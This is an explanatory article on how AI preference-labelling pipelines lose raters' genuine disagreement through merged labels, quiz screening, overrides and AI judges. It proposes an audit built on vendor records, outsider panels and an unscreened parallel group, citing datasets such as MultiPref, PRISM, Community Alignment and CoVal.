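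The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. A pair could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
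| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One reply refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements are about taste, and some come from mistakes that merging the labels would rightly remove. The moral disagreements are mainly over refusals. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply says there are none, and the other lists some. Raters also split more often over how to refuse than over whether to refuse, which fits the conflicting advice on refusals in developers' published rules. But the researchers inferred the causes without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another (kappa just under 0.6).

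Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 unseen pairs of replies. One model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong and opposite preferences. The scores alone give little sign that the second group of pairs was controversial.

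Training on every answer made the models less decisive but no better at telling split pairs from agreed ones. Given one of each, the standard model trained on all the labels picked out the split pair slightly less than half the time. Real models may therefore not reach the 0.85 in the earlier table. That figure assumes a model learns the true division of opinion on each kind of dilemma, whereas a real one sees three or four votes on each of thousands of different prompts and has to infer the division from the text. A single score per reply also can't represent disagreement, because a small gap between two scores could mean that everyone slightly prefers one reply or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions.

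Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores for replies B and A then has

mean = μ_B − μ_A
variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for people judging similar replies alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and anything beyond that as a preference. Suppose B leads by 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 1, the model predicts that about 16 per cent of raters will prefer A. If it is 3, the prediction is 37 per cent, although B's average lead is the same.

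On MultiPref, this model and the standard one both chose the reply that raters preferred about 66 per cent of the time. The chance of telling a split pair from an agreed one rose from 46 to 61.5 per cent, but the model would still miss many contested items.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing flagged items from training or handling them separately. Removing them has the same drawback as dropping items without consensus, because users will still ask the chatbot such questions and it will answer them based on what it learned from clear ones. Sending flagged items to more raters and keeping all their answers would be better.

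Replacing the raters' votes with an AI judge doesn't avoid the problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of pairs where raters disagreed, almost the same rate as on pairs where they agreed. When raters disagreed over a safety prompt that one reply answered and the other refused, the judge chose the reply that answered 68 per cent of the time. A client that used the judge's choices as labels would therefore usually side with the more permissive raters in these cases.

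## Testing whether a dataset has lost its raters' disagreement

A client that bought labels as a record of people's opinions can audit whether screening, review and filtering have narrowed the range of those opinions. The audit needs records the vendor should already have, a few hundred outsiders and some counting. It works best if the client plans it before collection starts, because a vendor can't recover answers it never saved. A client that hired raters to apply its own policy has less use for the audit, because it wanted them to agree.

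### Records to ask the vendor for

A finished file with one label per item is useless here. The client should ask for five kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Labels | Every answer, including discarded ones, with a code for the rater, the date and the order of the replies |
| Gold questions | The gold answer, who wrote it, the written reason and any later changes |
| Overrides | The answers before and after, the reviewer's code and reason, and tasks that a reviewer sent back |
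| Removals | Everyone who failed the quiz or lost the job, with the date, score and reason |
| Time and pay | Minutes spent, the time limit, the amount paid and any rejected work |

Codes are safer than names for identifying raters, because the file will link people to their views on subjects such as religion and abortion. The author of each gold answer matters because one person often writes many of them. If the same employee wrote all 100, the client should know who employed him and whether he had a policy to follow.

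### Sorting the gold questions

The auditor must next separate clear gold questions from contested ones without relying on the vendor's judgment or her own. She can show the questions to outsiders who have never taken the vendor's tests, ask which reply they think is better, and pay them regardless of how they answer. If at least 95 in 100 choose the same reply, she can treat the question as clear.

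A small sample of outsiders is not enough. Suppose 10 per cent of people dissent on a question. Under the same 95 per cent rule, the question would pass as clear about 39 per cent of the time with 20 outsiders, but only about 6 per cent of the time with 100.

The outsiders should also come from the places where people will use the chatbot, since a question can be clear in one country and contested in another. Chen and colleagues asked their benchmark's raters to mark each issue as global or regional, depending on whether it stays relevant outside its original culture. An auditor could cheaply add that question and sort the regional items separately for each country.

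### Comparing removals by view

Suppose 1,000 people applied for a job judging personal dilemmas. Before the quiz, the vendor gave them nine unscored dilemmas that set loyalty against fairness, each with two replies in random order. Of the applicants, 300 sided with the injured party in at least five of the nine, as Reply A does in the case of the stolen money. The gold answers favoured loyalty, so these 300 are the dissenters. By the end of the job, the vendor had removed 180 of the dissenters and 70 of the other 700 applicants.

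The removal rate was 60 per cent for dissenters and 10 per cent for other applicants, a ratio of six. The 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 4.7 to 7.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Dissenters made up 30 per cent of the applicants but 16 per cent of the 750 who stayed.

This comparison depends on the nine unscored dilemmas. If the auditor had instead counted people who missed contested gold questions as dissenters, that choice would have created part of the gap, because those misses helped get them removed.

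### What else could explain the gap

Some of the removed dissenters may have been careless. Someone who answers at random has an even chance of siding with the injured party in at least five of the nine dilemmas, so guessers should split equally between the two groups. Because there are fewer dissenters, guessers make up a larger share of them. If the vendor had removed 70 guessers from each group and nobody else, it would have removed 23 per cent of the dissenters and 10 per cent of the others, more than a twofold difference without any bias against a view.

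But guessing can't account for all 180 removals. Even if all 70 of the others were guessers, the auditor would expect only about 70 guessers among the removed dissenters, leaving about 110 unexplained.

To help check whether the removed dissenters were guessing, the vendor could show the nine dilemmas again later in the quiz, with the replies in the opposite order. A guesser would give the same answer to at least seven of the nine only 9 per cent of the time, while a rater who repeats each answer with 90 per cent probability would do so 95 per cent of the time. If about 110 of the 180 removed dissenters repeat at least seven answers, most of the 180 probably had a view and were removed anyway. The repeats have to come before any raters are removed, since removed raters can't take them afterwards.

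Careful raters are less consistent than that example assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that individual raters gave to pairs of very similar prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in *PluriHarms*. If careful raters repeated each choice only 80 per cent of the time, about a quarter of them would fail the test. The auditor should therefore use the test to estimate how many dissenters were careless, but the vendor shouldn't use it to remove individuals. The test also can't identify a rater who consistently misreads the task, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

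Dissenters might also have been recruited and tested under different conditions. Suppose the vendor recruited one batch of raters in a country where more people side with the injured party, and tested them in their second language. If that batch had 240 dissenters and 93 others, and the vendor removed three quarters of it and nobody from any other batch, those removals alone would produce the sixfold gap. Comparing dissenters with others in the same batch, language and month would then make the gap disappear.

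Gold questions with clear answers provide another check. If dissenters missed 6 per cent of them and other raters missed 5 per cent, poor work is unlikely to explain why the dissenters were removed. They may instead have been removed for missing time limits, which can be checked in the time and pay records. If so, the dataset still lost their views, and the remedy is to change the timer.

### Overrides and a parallel group

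Removal records don't show what happened to the labels of raters who stayed, so the auditor should next count overrides on contested items in each direction. Suppose reviewers checked 1,000 such labels, 300 for Reply A and 700 for Reply B, and changed 120 from A to B and 14 from B to A. They changed 40 per cent of the A labels and 2 per cent of the B labels, but would have changed similar proportions of each if they had only been correcting slips. Reviewers as divided as the raters would have made about as many changes each way, as in the earlier example. Neither explanation fits these counts, and the changes cut A's share from 30 to 19.4 per cent.

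A check can also be one-sided by design. Chen and colleagues had five AI models recheck the answers that raters had labelled appropriate, and sent an answer back if at least four models flagged it. Nobody rechecked the answers labelled inappropriate, so this step could only make the labels stricter. The researchers wanted to catch problems that raters had missed for lack of specialist knowledge. That is reasonable for false facts, but on a contested issue the same check would favour condemnation.

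Neither comparison will detect a rater who stayed in the job by hiding her opinion. For that, the auditor needs a parallel group, drawn at random from the same applicants, that works without the quiz, the review or time limits. Suppose 200 people from each group answer the question about the stolen money, and 32 per cent of the parallel group choose A, compared with 12 per cent of the screened raters.

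Some of the parallel group will be guessing. If a fraction g of them guess, then

true share = (observed share − g/2) / (1 − g)

The clear items give an estimate of g. If the group misses 5 per cent of them and careful people miss almost none, about 10 per cent are guessing, and the true share for A is 30 per cent. Two raters picked at random would then disagree 42 per cent of the time in the parallel group and 21 per cent in the screened one, so the screened group shows half as much disagreement. The correction matters more when the minority is small. With the same amount of guessing, a view that 5 per cent of people hold would appear to have 9.5 per cent support.

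### Collecting labels without enforcing agreement

A client that is starting a new job can avoid much of this loss. The vendor can write gold questions only on clear items, repeat some contested ones, and keep the rater's opinion apart from her reading of the client's policy. On the stolen money question, the form would ask three things:

- Which reply do the guidelines favour?
- Which reply do you think is better?
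- Out of 100 other raters, how many would think Reply A is better?

The vendor would score only the rater's answer about which response the policy favours, and only where the guidelines settle it. A rater could then say that the policy favours B but that she prefers A without risking her pay. If the client later changed its policy, the record of raters' own preferences would still be usable.

The Bayesian truth serum uses predictions like the third answer to set bonuses, but the answer is useful without any bonus. If raters predict on average that 30 in 100 people prefer A, but only 12 in 100 raters say they prefer it themselves, some may be hiding their opinions. They may also be overestimating how many people disagree with them, so the gap is a reason to run a parallel group but can't replace one.

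Jury learning lets a developer set each group's share of the verdict, which can restore a minority's weight after the data is collected. It requires each rater's individual labels and some record of which group she belongs to. It can't recover opinions that screening has suppressed. If a developer reserves three of ten jury seats for dissenters, but the dissenters who passed the quiz now give their real answer only 40 per cent of the time, those three seats will produce 1.2 dissenting votes on average.

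### What public datasets have kept

Several published datasets let outsiders test some of this. The table compares two widely used ones with two from 2025 and 2026.

| Dataset | People | Material | People per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 1 |
| Meta's Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
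| OpenAI's public-input data | About 1,000 | 986 prompts, four replies each | About 17 |

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, is the source of the figures for the first three. Anthropic's dataset doesn't separate the labels by rater, so nobody can use it to compare raters' answers. PRISM does, and it contains conversations in which people were asked to talk to chatbots about values or controversial subjects, along with neutral conversations for comparison. But each person wrote their own prompts, so the data can't show how 100 people would divide over the same dilemma.

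Community Alignment fills that gap. Its raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Meta gave them training and attention tests. Raters also wrote reasons for their choices in 44 per cent of the comparisons, and people audited those reasons. All of these checks can catch raters who aren't reading, regardless of which reply they prefer. But the audits would not be neutral if auditors rejected reasons because they disliked the values in them.

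### When the replies are too alike

Meta's researchers also found that disagreement can disappear before any rater sees the task. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for them in the five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between an ordinary chatbot reply and three written to express different values, such as a religious and a secular answer to someone grieving. People in every country were widely divided. When 21 AI models were given the same prompts, their English replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The replies leaned heavily towards secular values and individual self-expression.

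If a client builds its tasks from such replies, a devout rater may have to choose between two secular ones. Even if she answers carefully, passes every check and keeps her job, the data will not record her view. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. When they asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 per cent.

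The researchers tested whether the difference mattered for training by giving PRISM's prompts new replies and new labels. Models fine-tuned on the usual replies barely learned the intended values, winning about as often as chance against the original models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied replies won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A single AI judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well people's own labels would work. It is good evidence that training can't teach a preference that none of the replies reflect. An auditor should therefore read a sample of contested items and check that people on each side could have found a reply they liked.

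### What happened to disagreement in OpenAI's data

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. Three of the four replies reflected different opinions on how best to answer. Participants explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria for a good reply and could add their own.

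OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The figure would be the same whether everybody disagreed on a fifth of the prompts or a fifth of the people disagreed on all of them. OpenAI also warned that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

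*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January, provides the criteria from this study in two versions. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria, many of them in conflict. The core version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to legally avoid hiring them. On average, participants favoured both a criterion that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection and one that it should stay neutral and not scold. The core version includes neither, so it no longer shows the disagreement over whether a chatbot should moralise. Its criteria are that the chatbot should warn of legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only job advertisements.

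An ordinary accuracy test did not detect the loss. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts, and compared the crowd's combined ranking with the ranking each version of the criteria predicted. The full version put 75 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core version 76 per cent. Like NVIDIA's score on RewardBench, a good result on such a test is no evidence that minority views survived.

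The full version also narrows opinion a little. Language models removed criteria they classified as unclear, irrelevant or "excessively subjective", a label that could fit an unusual moral demand. The scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. No other participant saw the criteria that people wrote themselves, so each has one rating and a multiplier of 1. A ready-made criterion with 16 ratings has a multiplier of 2, so it counts twice as much at the same average. But Hitzig and colleagues published the full version so that others could combine the ratings differently. An auditor can't do that when a vendor delivers only merged labels.

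### Costs and objections

The most common objection to looser checks is that they let in spam. Removing contested gold questions should let in little extra spam, because they were no better than clear ones at catching careless raters in the earlier quiz example. Dropping review is riskier, because some reviewers do catch misread tasks. A client can keep review for those errors and record disagreement without acting on it. The remaining noise pulls contested items towards an even split, but the client can estimate and correct for that, as with the parallel group.

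The price of extra raters is a stronger objection. At $5 a label, three raters on each of 5,000 dilemmas cost $75,000, and ten raters cost $250,000. Meta had ten or more people answer only a subset of its prompts, which is a sensible compromise. The audit is cheaper. At $20 an hour, 100 outsiders working for two and a half hours would cost $5,000, and a parallel group of 200 working for three hours would cost $12,000. Researchers have also objected to the cost of repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a small repeated subset is enough to be informative, but they don't say how small it can be.

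Developers have good reason to choose one policy for a chatbot, but not to delete the evidence about what people think. They may feel they can't train a chatbot on a disagreement, since it has to give some reply to the person whose friend stole the money. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that no reply could satisfy all the criteria in many of their full lists. But if the client keeps the full labels, it can see how many people its policy overrules and can reconsider later.

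Volunteers do not represent the public either. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Meta could balance only 2,215 of its 3,603 raters by age, gender and ethnicity, and PRISM's balanced samples cover 473 people in the United States and Britain. A parallel group has the same weakness, because it consists of people who applied for the job. It can show what disagreement the vendor's process removed among its applicants, but not what the wider public would have said.

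### How often published work reports enough

Outsiders can rarely run such an audit on published research. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers gave the number of items for 86 per cent of tasks and something about recruitment for 90.4 per cent, but described raters' training for only 18.7 per cent and released the guidelines for 34.1 per cent. Tasks on subjective matters such as hate speech and bias were no better documented overall, although a rater's background matters most there. The model matched the researchers' agreed answers about as closely as two people matched each other, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

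Mei and colleagues found that 22 per cent of the papers they reviewed described a procedure for ensuring quality and 29 per cent mentioned pay. The typical paper reported 7 of the 20 details they looked for, even though they gave credit for any information on a detail. Some of the many papers that don't mention filtering may not have removed any raters, but readers can't tell.

A paper can also mention a filter without publishing the answers it removed, so probably only a very small share of papers would support the whole audit. A client buying its own data can avoid this problem by writing the five records and a parallel group into the contract before the first applicant takes the quiz.
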